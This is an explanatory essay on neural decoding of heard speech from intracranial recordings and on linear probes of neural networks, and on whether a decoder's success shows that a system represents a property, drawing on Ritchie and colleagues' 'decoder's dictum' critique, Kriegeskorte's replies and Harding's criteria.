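# Does decoding show representation? Perceived speech in intracranial recordings and probes of neural networks

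## How speech is decoded from brain electrodes and properties from network activations

Neural decoding means predicting what a person perceives, does or intends from a recording of their brain activity. In some studies, researchers play speech to patients who have electrodes inside the skull, then try to reconstruct the sound or the words from the electrical signals alone. Machine-learning researchers do something similar with artificial neural networks. They feed a network an input such as a sentence and record the values its units take in response, called activations. They then train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from those activations, such as whether a given word is a noun or a verb.

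Decoding speech from brain electrodes and decoding properties from network activations follow the same steps. Researchers record some of the brain's or network's internal activity while it processes an input. They choose a target property, such as the pitch of a voice or the part of speech of a word, and train a decoder, a function with adjustable weights, to predict that property from the activity. A decoder for network activations is called a probe. When a decoder predicts well, researchers commonly conclude that the system represents the property. Others dispute this, and much of the dispute is about how researchers record the activity, fit the decoder and score the result.

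### Electrodes inside the skull

Intracranial recordings of speech perception come mostly from people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes in these patients and wait for seizures to occur so that they can find the tissue where the seizures start and remove it. The electrodes generally stay in for one to two weeks, according to *The Potential of Stereotactic-EEG for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 review, and during that time patients who agree to take part in a study can listen to words or stories. Surgeons choose where to place the electrodes based only on clinical need, so researchers cannot control how much of the auditory cortex is covered, and coverage varies between patients.

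These recordings are called intracranial EEG (iEEG) and come in two forms. For electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons remove a piece of skull and lay strips or grids of electrodes on the surface of the brain. For stereo-electroencephalography (sEEG), they insert thin probes, each carrying a row of contacts, deep into the brain. Hospitals have used ECoG since 1939, but many centres now prefer sEEG. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, a 2026 review, describes sEEG as less invasive and less prone to complications such as bleeding and infection.

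For decoding, grids and depth electrodes differ mainly in coverage. A grid covers a continuous patch of surface, so it suits the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along the side of the brain that responds strongly to speech. Depth electrodes sample sparsely, but they reach tissue that a grid cannot, including Heschl's gyrus, which lies inside a fold and is the site of primary auditory cortex.

Each contact on either kind of electrode measures a local field potential, the summed electrical activity of a large population of neurons spread over several cubic millimetres (*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, 2026). Neither kind normally isolates single neurons. Most speech researchers extract the signal's power at roughly 70 to 150 cycles per second, which they call high gamma.

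Researchers have a physiological reason for using high gamma. Ray and Maunsell (2011), in *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, separated high gamma from the slower gamma rhythms in monkeys and concluded that it largely reflects the firing of neurons near the electrode. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023) supports this in human speech cortex. It reports recordings from 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus while participants listened to sentences, and the activity of neurons across all the cortical layers predicted the high-frequency signal at the surface. High gamma is therefore a blurred measure of local firing. Scalp electrodes capture it poorly because the skull and scalp filter out the higher frequencies.

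Researchers filter the raw signal to the high-gamma band, compute the envelope (the slowly changing strength of the oscillation) and reduce the result to about 100 values per second for each electrode. They reduce the sound in a similar way, then align the two series in time. One way to ensure accurate alignment is to record the sound and the brain activity on the same equipment. In *Causal evidence from invasive recordings reveals distributed acoustic feature encoding* (2026), the experimenters sent the playback signal to a spare input of the recording system as well as to the patient's earphones, which let them align the recordings to the millisecond.

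A biological delay remains because cortex responds some time after the sound arrives. *Towards decoding brain activity during passive listening of speech* (Fodor, Csapó and Arthur, 2024) used recordings of Dutch patients watching a film and shifted the audio by about 150 milliseconds, the assumed average delay. The other common solution is to give the decoder the brain signal at many delays, so that fitting determines which ones are useful.

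### From electrode signals to a spectrogram

The usual target for reconstructing heard speech is a spectrogram: a grid of numbers with one row for each band of sound frequencies and one column for each moment, where each number gives the energy in that band at that moment. The standard way to predict it is linear. Let $R(t,n)$ be the high-gamma activity at electrode $n$ and time $t$. The reconstructed energy in frequency band $f$ at time $t$ is then

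$$\hat{S}(t,f)=\sum_{n}\sum_{\tau} g(\tau,f,n)\,R(t+\tau,n).$$

The estimate for each frequency band is a weighted sum of the signals from every electrode at several delays $\tau$ after the sound. Each combination of electrode and delay has its own weight $g$, and each frequency band has its own set of weights.

The number of weights grows quickly because each electrode needs a weight for every combination of delay and frequency band. Pasley, David and colleagues (2012), in *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, used 32 frequency bands and 100 delays spaced 10 milliseconds apart. A patient with 50 electrodes would need 5,000 weights for each band, or 160,000 in total. Each patient had 2.5 to 17.5 minutes of training data, or 15,000 to 105,000 time points.

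Fitting starts from least squares: choose the weights that make the average squared difference between the true and the reconstructed spectrogram as small as possible. With so many weights and so little data, plain least squares would also fit the noise, and the weights would then fail on new recordings. Researchers therefore add a constraint, which they call regularisation. The most common version is ridge regression. *Neural attentional-filter mechanisms of listening success in middle-aged and older individuals*, a 2021 study of scalp recordings, gives the solution in closed form:

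$$g=(R^{T}R+\lambda m I)^{-1}R^{T}s.$$

Here $R$ is a table with a row for each time point and a column for each combination of channel and delay, $s$ is the sound feature to reconstruct, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $m$ adjusts the penalty to the scale of each person's data. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty and keeps the weights closer to zero. Software such as *The Multivariate Temporal Response Function (mTRF) Toolbox* carries out this computation.

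Pasley and colleagues achieved a similar result with a different method. Their algorithm adjusted the weights step by step, repeatedly checked its predictions on data not used for fitting, and stopped once 50 further steps had brought no improvement. Most weights stayed at zero, so fitting the model also selected the informative electrodes.

### Reading a network with a linear probe

Unlike researchers who record from patients' brains, those who study neural networks can read every activation exactly and run the same input as often as they like. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates probing with a network trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The researcher runs texts through the network and trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the activations at some layer. The network was not trained to label parts of speech, so the labels come from a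 second dataset, which the researcher chooses.

The simplest probe is linear, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it its usual form. If $h_k$ is the list of activations at layer $k$, the probe computes

$$f_k(h_k)=\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k+b).$$

The product $W h_k$ contains one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label, and $b$ adds a constant to each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for noun, verb and adjective become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution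 that is only locally best. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

To compare layers, researchers fit a separate probe of the same kind to each one and compare the probes' error rates. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A probe on the input image got 99 percent of new images wrong. The error rate fell at almost every step through the network, reaching 31 percent at the end.

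To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each feature over the whole image, which left 256 numbers in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. The later probes therefore had more inputs, which complicates the comparison with the earlier ones. But the extra inputs cannot fully explain the drop in error, because it also fell from 77 to 51 percent across the six blocks that each had 1,024 features.

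In the same paper, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across its layers of random weights. A layer can evidently make a property easier to decode without being trained.

### Held-out data and the measures of success

A decoder with enough weights can reproduce its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as the penalty $\lambda$ or when to stop fitting. They keep the test set aside until the end, and the score on it is the held-out accuracy. Pasley and colleagues used 80 percent of their trials for training and 10 percent for each of the other two sets, then repeated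 the random division several times and averaged the results.

Data splits of the same size can produce tests of different difficulty. A test on new sentences from a speaker in the training data is easier than a test on new speakers and new words.

Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ($r$) | How closely the reconstructed values rise and fall with the true ones; 1 is perfect, 0 is no linear relation | True values 1, 2, 3, 4 and reconstructed values 2, 1, 4, 3 give $r=0.6$ |
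| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 | Speech moments scored 0.9 and 0.4, silent ones 0.6 and 0.1: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
| Word error rate | Wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in the true text; lower is better | One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give 20% |
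| Retrieval accuracy | How often the decoder's output matches the correct item better than any other in a list of candidates | The right sentence comes first in 30 trials of 100, from a list of 50: 30%, where guessing gives 2% |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance. Researchers often estimate it by shuffling the data so that the reconstructions are no longer paired with the right sounds, then computing the score again. Pasley and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each patient. A result higher than nearly all the shuffled scores is statistically significant, but it can still be small. For example, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to about 8 percent of the variance.

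### Three studies of heard speech

The figure of 0.28 is the average Pasley and colleagues reported in 2012. They recorded ECoG from 15 patients who heard either single words or whole sentences, and reconstructed the spectrogram with the linear method. Every patient's score was above chance, but scores depended heavily on electrode coverage. The four patients with densely packed grids averaged 0.43, while the six with five or fewer responsive electrodes over the superior temporal gyrus averaged 0.19. Nearly all the predictive power came from the high-gamma band.

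The researchers then tried to identify words in one patient with a dense electrode grid, ranking 47 candidate words and pseudowords by how closely their true spectrograms matched each reconstruction. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and ranking the right word first gives 1, the median score was 0.89 when they averaged several repetitions of a word and 0.76 for single trials. At 0.89, about five wrong candidates still matched better than the right one. The reconstructions were not clearly intelligible when played as sound.

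In the same study, whether fast changes in the sound could be decoded depended on how the researchers described the sound. When the target was the spectrogram, a linear decoder followed slow changes in the loudness of each frequency band but did no better than chance on changes faster than eight per second. Pasley and colleagues then used a linear decoder on the same recordings to predict modulation energy, which directly represents how fast the sound is fluctuating at each moment. This decoder did better on the fast changes.

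Mesgarani and colleagues (2014), in *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, worked mainly in the opposite direction, from the sound to the response. Six patients with dense electrode grids listened to 500 sentences spoken by 400 people. For each electrode, the researchers measured the average response to each of 33 English phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish words, and counted how many pairs of phonemes they could tell apart from those responses. Most electrodes responded to a family of phonemes rather than a single one. One electrode responded to plosives such as p, t and k, another to hissing sounds such as s and z, and another to the nasals m, n and ng. The phonemes were easiest to separate about 150 milliseconds after they began, the same delay that Fodor and colleagues later used to align their audio.

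Mesgarani and colleagues also used a linear regression decoder on all the electrodes together to predict the pitch of the voice and its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. These quantities are correlated in speech, so a decoder could predict one indirectly, through another. To prevent this, they first removed the part of each quantity that the others could predict, then decoded the remainder. Accuracy was still well above chance.

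The reconstructions became intelligible, within limits, with Akbari, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2019), in *Towards reconstructing intelligible speech from the human auditory cortex*. Their five patients had depth electrodes, surface grids or both, and listened to 30 minutes of stories. The researchers compared a linear decoder with a deep neural network, using each to predict either the spectrogram or the settings of a vocoder, a speech synthesiser controlled by quantities such as pitch and the overall shape of the sound spectrum. All four combinations used the same recordings.

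In the main test, the patients heard four speakers say the digits zero to nine. Neither the digits nor the speakers had appeared in the training recordings. Eleven listeners then heard the reconstructions and named the digits. They got 75 percent right with the deep network and the vocoder. He, Siok and Wang's 2026 review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives a figure of 45 percent for the linear decoder with the spectrogram. Listeners also correctly identified whether the speaker was a man or a woman 80 percent of the time with the deep network and the vocoder, but only at chance level with the other three combinations.

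The listeners who scored 75 percent knew that every sound was one of ten digits, so guessing would have given 10 percent. Each digit's brain response came from six repetitions. Akbari and colleagues found that adding low-frequency signals, below 50 cycles per second, to high gamma improved the reconstruction. High gamma is therefore a convenient choice of signal, but other parts of the recording also carry information about the sound.

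The field has grown fast since then. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 920 studies and datasets up to September 2026, more than half of them from 2024 or later. Much of the recent progress has been with people with paralysis, whose attempts to speak decoders can now turn into whole sentences, as text or as a synthetic voice. For heard speech, *High-fidelity neural speech reconstruction through an efficient acoustic-linguistic dual-pathway framework* (Li, Guo and colleagues) reports a word error rate of 18.9 percent from 20 minutes of recordings per patient, using speech generators trained beforehand on other people's speech.

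Speech decoding does not always succeed. Fodor et al. used a public dataset and fairly simple neural networks, and reported no breakthrough. He et al. list the problems that remain for intracranial speech decoding generally: many decoders work only for the person whose data trained them, they transfer badly between electrode layouts, and research groups score their results in ways that are hard to compare.

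### From accuracy to representation

Accurate decoding is enough for engineers who want to give a patient a voice. Most researchers who study heard speech, and nearly all who use probes, also want to find out what the system itself does with its input, and they take the decoder's success as evidence. Mesgarani and colleagues suggested, based on the accuracy of their regression, that variation in pitch and formants is "well represented" in the superior temporal gyrus. Pasley and colleagues treated reconstruction as a way to find which features of speech the cortex preserves at that stage of hearing.

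Research on networks has developed in the same way. Alain and Bengio describe probing as a way to test whether a given part of a network contains information about some factor, without specifying which factor. Belinkov collected the conclusions that researchers drew from successful probes in the years that followed. Some wrote that the activations were of good quality with respect to the property, others that the network stored the property in readable form or that it could be extracted. A few took success as a clue to how the network performs its own task. Many also took a probe's failure as a sign that the property was absent or that the network could not use it.

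The vocabulary varies, but in both fields the argument has the same three steps:

1. A decoder, trained on recorded activity from a system, predicts a property of new inputs better than chance.
2. Therefore the activity carries information about that property.
3. Therefore the system represents that property.

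## The difference between carrying information and representing it

Critics of this argument focus on its last step, from carrying information to representing it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named the whole inference the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false.

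Whether they are right depends partly on what "represent" means. They use a modest definition, on which a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses them to keep track of its age, so on this definition they do not represent it.

*Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defends much of the practice that Ritchie and colleagues criticise, but defines representation in almost the same way. It defines a representation as a pattern of activity whose function is to convey information. Calling a pattern a representation therefore implies that downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. The two sides mainly disagree about how much a decoder can reveal about a representation.

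Other researchers use the word "represent" more loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts its uses into three levels. At the loosest level, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next level, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or come in a format the system could use. At the strictest level, the system must actually use the information. The paper doesn't single out one level as correct, because each suits different research.

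The definition of representation matters a great deal when judging decoders. If representing a property only requires carrying information about it, a successful decoder is enough to show representation. On a stricter definition, a system represents a property when one of its states carries information about the property, later stages can read the information in that form, and they use the state because of the information it carries. Inferring representation from decoding then takes further argument.

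### The premises behind the dictum

Researchers who rely on the dictum seldom spell out why it should hold, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning for them. They find four premises:

1. If a decoder can tell experimental conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about those conditions.
2. If the brain encodes something in the joint activity of many neurons, some way of decoding it must exist, because later stages of the brain have to decode it.
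3. A representation is a state that carries information, in a format suited to that job.
4. A linear decoder resembles the way the brain reads its own signals.

The decoder therefore stands in for the downstream neurons. If a weighted sum can extract the information, the next neurons can extract it too. The information is then in a format they can use, and a state that carries information in a usable format is a representation.

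Nobody in this dispute denies that decoding reveals information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out the mathematics for probes. Let $Z$ be the target property and $h$ the activations. The information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss $L$ on new data cannot fall below $H(Z\mid h)$. Therefore

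$$I(Z;h)\ge H(Z)-L.$$

Suppose half the words in a dataset are nouns and half are verbs, so the initial uncertainty about part of speech is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about part of speech. A probe with a loss of 1 bit doesn't show whether the activations carry this information, because a better probe might still succeed.

But almost any stage of processing passes this test. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a linear decoder that learns to distinguish the brain's responses to one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog. It would work on new recordings of responses to the same two pictures even if the recordings came from the retina, since any two different pictures produce different patterns there. To find out whether a region distinguishes cats from dogs, researchers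 must test the decoder on pictures of other cats and dogs. Similarly, everything a listener learns from a sound must pass through the auditory nerve, so the nerve carries information about every word the listener recognises.

Alain and Bengio's probes of an image network show that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. The probe on the input image nearly always failed, although every later layer computes its activations from that input and so cannot hold more information about the photograph than the input does. The layers change the format of the information, and a linear probe is sensitive to format.

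The claim that a neural code must be decodable is also hard to dispute, but it only lets us infer decodability from representation, and the dictum needs the reverse inference. It also guarantees only that some decoder would work on the neurons' full activity, not that a particular laboratory's decoder will work on a particular recording. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study by Dubois and colleagues of the face patches in macaque monkeys, areas with many neurons that respond to faces. Recordings from single neurons in the front patches showed a strong code for whose face the monkey was seeing, but researchers could not decode it from brain scans of the same areas.

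Ritchie and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, the view that representations are states that carry information in a suitable format. This view comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, and many neuroscientists hold something like it. One can object that too many states qualify as representations under this view, but Ritchie and colleagues want to show that the dictum fails even for someone who accepts the view.

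Ritchie and colleagues challenge the comparison between linear decoders and the brain. Researchers make this comparison because a neuron can, roughly speaking, add up its inputs with different weights, so a single neuron could compute what a linear decoder computes. This is also why they distrust more powerful decoders. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that a nonlinear decoder's results might reflect the decoder's own properties rather than those of neurons. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy" too. Training finds whichever weighted sum separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron computes that sum.

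Kriegeskorte and Douglas, who are friendlier to decoding, give an example in which a decoder relies on a measurement that carries no information about the stimulus. One measurement responds to the stimulus but also contains noise. A second contains the same noise and nothing about the stimulus. The best linear decoder gives the second measurement a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels the noise in the first. The subtraction is statistically sound, but it isn't evidence that the brain does the same. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes the general problem as a confusion of receivers. The question was whether the rest of the brain can interpret the activity, but researchers show only that they can interpret it themselves.

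A decoder of intracranial recordings resembles the neurons that use the brain's signals less than a probe resembles the later layers of a network. A decoder of heard speech receives the high-gamma power at a few dozen contacts, each of which sums the activity of many neurons, and no neuron in the brain receives that input. In an artificial network, later layers receive exactly the numbers that the probe receives, and usually begin by computing weighted sums of them, but the probe's weights need not match the network's. Kumar et al. (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe is likely to use features unrelated to its target concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

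### Orientation and motion in visual cortex

Ritchie and colleagues take their main evidence from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They choose the visual system because researchers know a good deal about what its regions represent, so the dictum should work there if it works anywhere.

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. Neurons that respond most to the same angle sit together in columns, which are about 2 millimetres across in humans, according to Ritchie and colleagues. A typical voxel is more than 2 millimetres on each side, so it should blur neighbouring columns together. Yet a linear decoder can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from V1 voxels.

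There are several possible explanations. Each voxel may contain slightly more columns of one preference than another, and the decoder may pool these small imbalances. It may instead use a much coarser bias in how V1 maps the visual field, particularly one related to lines that radiate from the centre of gaze. Or it may pick up activity caused by the edges of the striped patch. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues reported in 2017 that edge activity is not necessary to explain the result, but more than one explanation remains possible.

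Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to a particular direction, whereas fewer than half the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for direction. A later study found that the early visual areas have an overall bias in their response to different directions, which V5/MT+ lacks. A decoder can use this bias, which probably explains the higher accuracy in V1.

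Someone who followed the dictum would have reached an acceptable conclusion in both cases, because V1 does represent orientation and many of its neurons do respond to motion. Neither case is therefore quite a counterexample, but both undermine the reasoning behind the dictum. The decoder succeeded for reasons that may have little to do with how the region encodes the property, and ranking the two motion areas by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order.

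Ritchie and colleagues mention a better counterexample in passing. Williams and colleagues showed people objects at the edge of their vision and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that handles the centre of gaze. That part received no direct input from the objects, and V1 does not normally encode object shape. They took the result as a sign of feedback from other areas, an interpretation that does not require V1 to represent shape.

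It is uncertain how far this applies to speech. The puzzles about voxels and columns are specific to fMRI, and high gamma follows the firing of nearby neurons more directly than blood oxygen does. There is also independent evidence about what speech cortex responds to. For example, Mesgarani and colleagues found that activity at single electrodes is selective for families of phonemes. But an electrode contact also pools many neurons, and a decoder that combines dozens of contacts can exploit accidental imbalances between them, as it can with voxels.

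### Decoding decimal digits from binary states

Even when a decoder uses exactly the right information, its success doesn't show how the system represents that information. In *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, Popov and colleagues simulated a system that represents numbers in binary and described those numbers by their decimal features. Decoding succeeded even though the system didn't use decimal.

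For example, suppose a system stores the numbers 0 to 15 in four units, each either on or off. The units stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 13 is on, on, off, on. Suppose we train a linear probe to output the tens digit, which is 1 for numbers from 10 to 15 and 0 for the rest. The probe can get every number right by giving the units the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, adding the weights of the units that are on, and checking whether the total is at least 10. For 13 it computes $8+4+0+1=13$ and outputs 1. For 9 it computes $8+0+0+1=9$ and outputs 0.

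But the system has no unit for tens and need not work with them. The probe succeeds because a fixed rule connects binary numerals to decimal ones, and part of that rule happens to be a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

The method that Popov and colleagues had in mind usually runs in the opposite direction, from stimulus to brain response. Researchers describe each stimulus by a list of features, learn to predict the brain's response from those features, and then identify a new stimulus by finding the one whose predicted response best matches the actual response. This also works in the example. The last binary unit is on for every odd number, and whether a number is odd depends only on its last decimal digit, so a researcher who described the numbers in decimal would predict that unit perfectly and might conclude that the system encodes decimal digits.

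The simulated system does represent the numbers, so a researcher who used decoding to conclude only that would be right. The mistake is to assume that the system uses the researcher's own description of the stimulus. In speech research, decoding a spectrogram from auditory cortex shows that the activity is systematically related to energy in different frequency bands, but not that the cortex has anything like a grid of frequencies and moments. If cortex encoded phonetic features such as hissing or nasal sound, researchers could still reconstruct a rough spectrogram, because each kind of speech sound has a typical distribution of energy.

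Comparing several descriptions of a sound helps somewhat. Pasley and colleagues' results suggest that modulation energy is a better description than the spectrogram of how cortex encodes fast changes in sound, which a single successful decoder could not have shown.

### Three defences of the dictum, and a repair

Ritchie and colleagues list six studies and reviews, published between 2005 and 2014, as evidence against the defence that no careful scientist believes the dictum. Several are by people who developed the methods, and the list covers fMRI, scalp recordings and recordings from single cells. For example, Kriegeskorte and Kievit wrote in 2013 that a property is explicitly represented if a linear combination of neurons' activities can read it out. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions, including several decoding studies of V1 that draw conclusions about attention or expectation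 without making claims about what V1 represents.

Another defence restricts the dictum to the regions where decoding works best. Object categories, for instance, are easier to decode from the inferior temporal cortex than from early visual areas, and other evidence links the inferior temporal cortex to object recognition. But the motion result shows that the best region for decoding need not be the specialised one. Ritchie and colleagues add that this defence would make poor decoding a sign that a region does not represent the property, and the macaque face patches show that this sign can be very unreliable.

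The most promising defence appeals to behaviour. If a region's activity predicts what a person will do, the brain seems more likely to be using it. Williams and colleagues recorded brain activity while people judged the shapes of objects. The researchers could decode shape from both the early visual areas and a later one, the lateral occipital cortex. They could decode it from the later area only when people answered correctly, but from the early areas even when people made mistakes. This suggests that only the later area's information guided the answers.

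Ritchie and colleagues agree that linking decoded information to behaviour is valuable, but think it falls short of showing representation. Information in one region can correlate with behaviour because a later region transforms it into a usable form. For instance, V1 activity can predict whether a person will experience a visual illusion because early processing affects later processing. This doesn't show that V1 itself holds the content in a form that guides the response.

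They propose testing the structure of the activity against a psychological theory of how people use that structure. Psychologists have long described stimuli as points in a space, with similar stimuli close together, and used the distances between them to predict people's choices and reaction times. If the distances between patterns of brain activity predict the same behaviour, the format of the activity seems to matter for that behaviour.

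They give two examples. In the first, Sha and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pictures of animals and objects, then looked for brain activity with a matching structure. The matching activity varied along a single scale from less to more animate, with no sharp break between animals and objects. In the second, Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues measured how far each pattern of activity lay from a linear decoder's boundary between two categories. People responded faster to pictures whose patterns lay further from the boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

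This is a clear improvement on accuracy alone, because it tests a specific claim about how the brain uses the information. But the evidence is still correlational. If one region passed its activity to the next without changing the distances, both would predict reaction times equally well, even if only the second led to the response. Ritchie and colleagues do not say that their examples settle what the brain represents, and researchers generally have to intervene on the activity to show that the brain uses the information. The proposal also requires behavioural data. Many recordings of heard speech come from patients who only listen to stories or watch a film, so there are no choices or reaction times to compare with the activity.

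### The case for linear readability

Kriegeskorte and his co-authors have a good reply to the objection that linear decoding is too easy a test. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen call a representation explicit if biological neurons can decode it in a single step, and many stages of the brain contain information that is not explicit in this sense. The retina carries all the visual information a person has about which object is in view, but the patterns for different objects are so tangled that no weighted sum can separate them across new views and new examples. Linear decoders can separate many of the objects using responses in the inferior temporal cortex.

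No stage of this processing can add information about the image, and most stages lose some, but the processing is useful because it changes the information's format. Baker and colleagues describe the intermediate stages as turning unusable information into usable information. The same account fits the way the error of Alain and Bengio's probes falls through the layers of a trained network. Linear decoding is a practical way to track this change, and it lets researchers test a definite hypothesis because a linear decoder can fail.

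However, a linear test only approximates whether information is usable. Baker and colleagues point out that single neurons can compute some nonlinear functions, so a linear test may miss information that the next neuron could use. Neurons also connect to only a fraction of their neighbours, so a weighted sum over a whole region may describe a calculation that no neuron can perform. Whether a format is usable always depends on the user. For example, an encrypted file contains its original text, but only someone with the key can read it.

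Kriegeskorte does not claim that decoding information shows that the brain uses it. He and Diedrichsen write that people who call linearly decodable information an explicit representation do so with the "tacit assumption that downstream neurons actually do use the information". Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that decoded information might serve as a representation and that the success of a single decoder constrains theories only weakly. His position by 2019 was therefore more cautious than the 2013 definition that Ritchie and colleagues criticised. Researchers still disagree about whether the tacit assumption is a reasonable default. Baker and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, call it reasonable but not always justified.

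### Representations that can be wrong

Philosophers usually also require that a representation can be wrong, which most decoding studies do not test. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, illustrate this requirement with measles spots and a fuel gauge. If spots mean that a child has measles, then the child has measles; if it turns out otherwise, the spots meant something else. A fuel gauge, however, can indicate that there is fuel in an empty tank, and we then say that the gauge is wrong. Thoughts can be wrong in the same way, and on the usual view, so can the brain states behind them.

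Correlations alone do not easily account for error. Suppose a brain area responds to faces and occasionally to electrical sockets that look like faces. One could say that it represents faces and makes mistakes about sockets. But its activity also correlates well with the category "face or face-like socket", and under that description it never makes a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses it for neural networks. A common answer appeals to function. If evolution or learning shaped the area to help an animal find faces, then its response to a socket is an error. Networks did not evolve, but training may give their states functions in a similar way.

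A decoder's mistakes do not show whether the brain has misrepresented something. Gessell and colleagues imagine an experiment in which every living thing is small and every non-living thing is large. If a decoder then labels a cow "non-living", the brain may have misrepresented the cow as non-living, it may have correctly represented the cow as large, or the error may be the decoder's alone. Studying trials on which participants make mistakes could help to separate these possibilities, but Gessell and colleagues doubt that it would be enough, because people also err through tiredness or by pressing the wrong button.

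The same ambiguity affects speech decoding. If a patient hears "bat" as "pat", a decoder that tracked the patient's perception would output "pat". A researcher who scored the decoder against the audio that was played would count that as an error.

Harding turns these ideas into three criteria for networks. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information for its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as components that different theories can adapt, and gives each a test that uses probes. A successful probe meets the first criterion. The test for use is to remove the information and check whether the network's performance worsens in the expected way.

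To illustrate error, Harding imagines that BERT, a language network, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the network has treated "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" would fit this explanation, but the probe itself might be wrong. Harding proposes changing the activations until every plausible probe outputs "noun", while leaving other properties unchanged. If the network then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

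*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this last criterion, arguing that calling a state a misrepresentation does not by itself explain a failure. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps criteria similar to information and use but considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes.

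More permissive theories hold that representing is a matter of carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses these theories and applies them to a network in which probes could recover the state of a game board from internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. On these theories, the probe results are direct evidence of representation. This position is consistent, but it reaches that conclusion by weakening what "represents" means.

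The philosopher Rosa Cao takes a pragmatic view, counting a pattern as a representation if researchers can repeatedly pick it out with some probe and can manipulate it with effects that fit its supposed role. In the slides *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) distinguishes patterns that vary with something of interest from states that play a functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Cao does not want to forbid calling the first kind representations. In a podcast discussion from The Transmitter (2025), Cao said that the harm comes from equivocating between the senses and pretending to have an explanation. Edouard Machery, also a philosopher, replied that neuroscientists do keep the senses apart. The six examples Ritchie and colleagues list suggest that some neuroscientists have not done so, at least in print.

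### Prediction and explanation

This difference doesn't matter to someone building a device that uses brain activity to produce speech or move a robotic arm. The device's output has to be right, and any reliable signal will do. Ritchie and colleagues observe that researchers who build such devices pay little attention to whether their decoders resemble anything in the brain, and don't draw conclusions about brain function from the decoders' success. Ritchie and colleagues think decoding in cognitive neuroscience usually provides no better support for such conclusions.

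Including low-frequency signals improved Akbari and colleagues' speech reconstructions. That is reason enough to use them in a speech device, but it doesn't show whether they are part of how cortex processes speech or only a by-product that tracks the sound.

An explanation also has to cover cases that have not occurred. If a network represents, in Harding's sense, whether a noun is singular or plural, then losing that representation would make it start choosing the wrong verb forms. A decoder's accuracy on new sentences does not test this, because the network is working normally on all of them.

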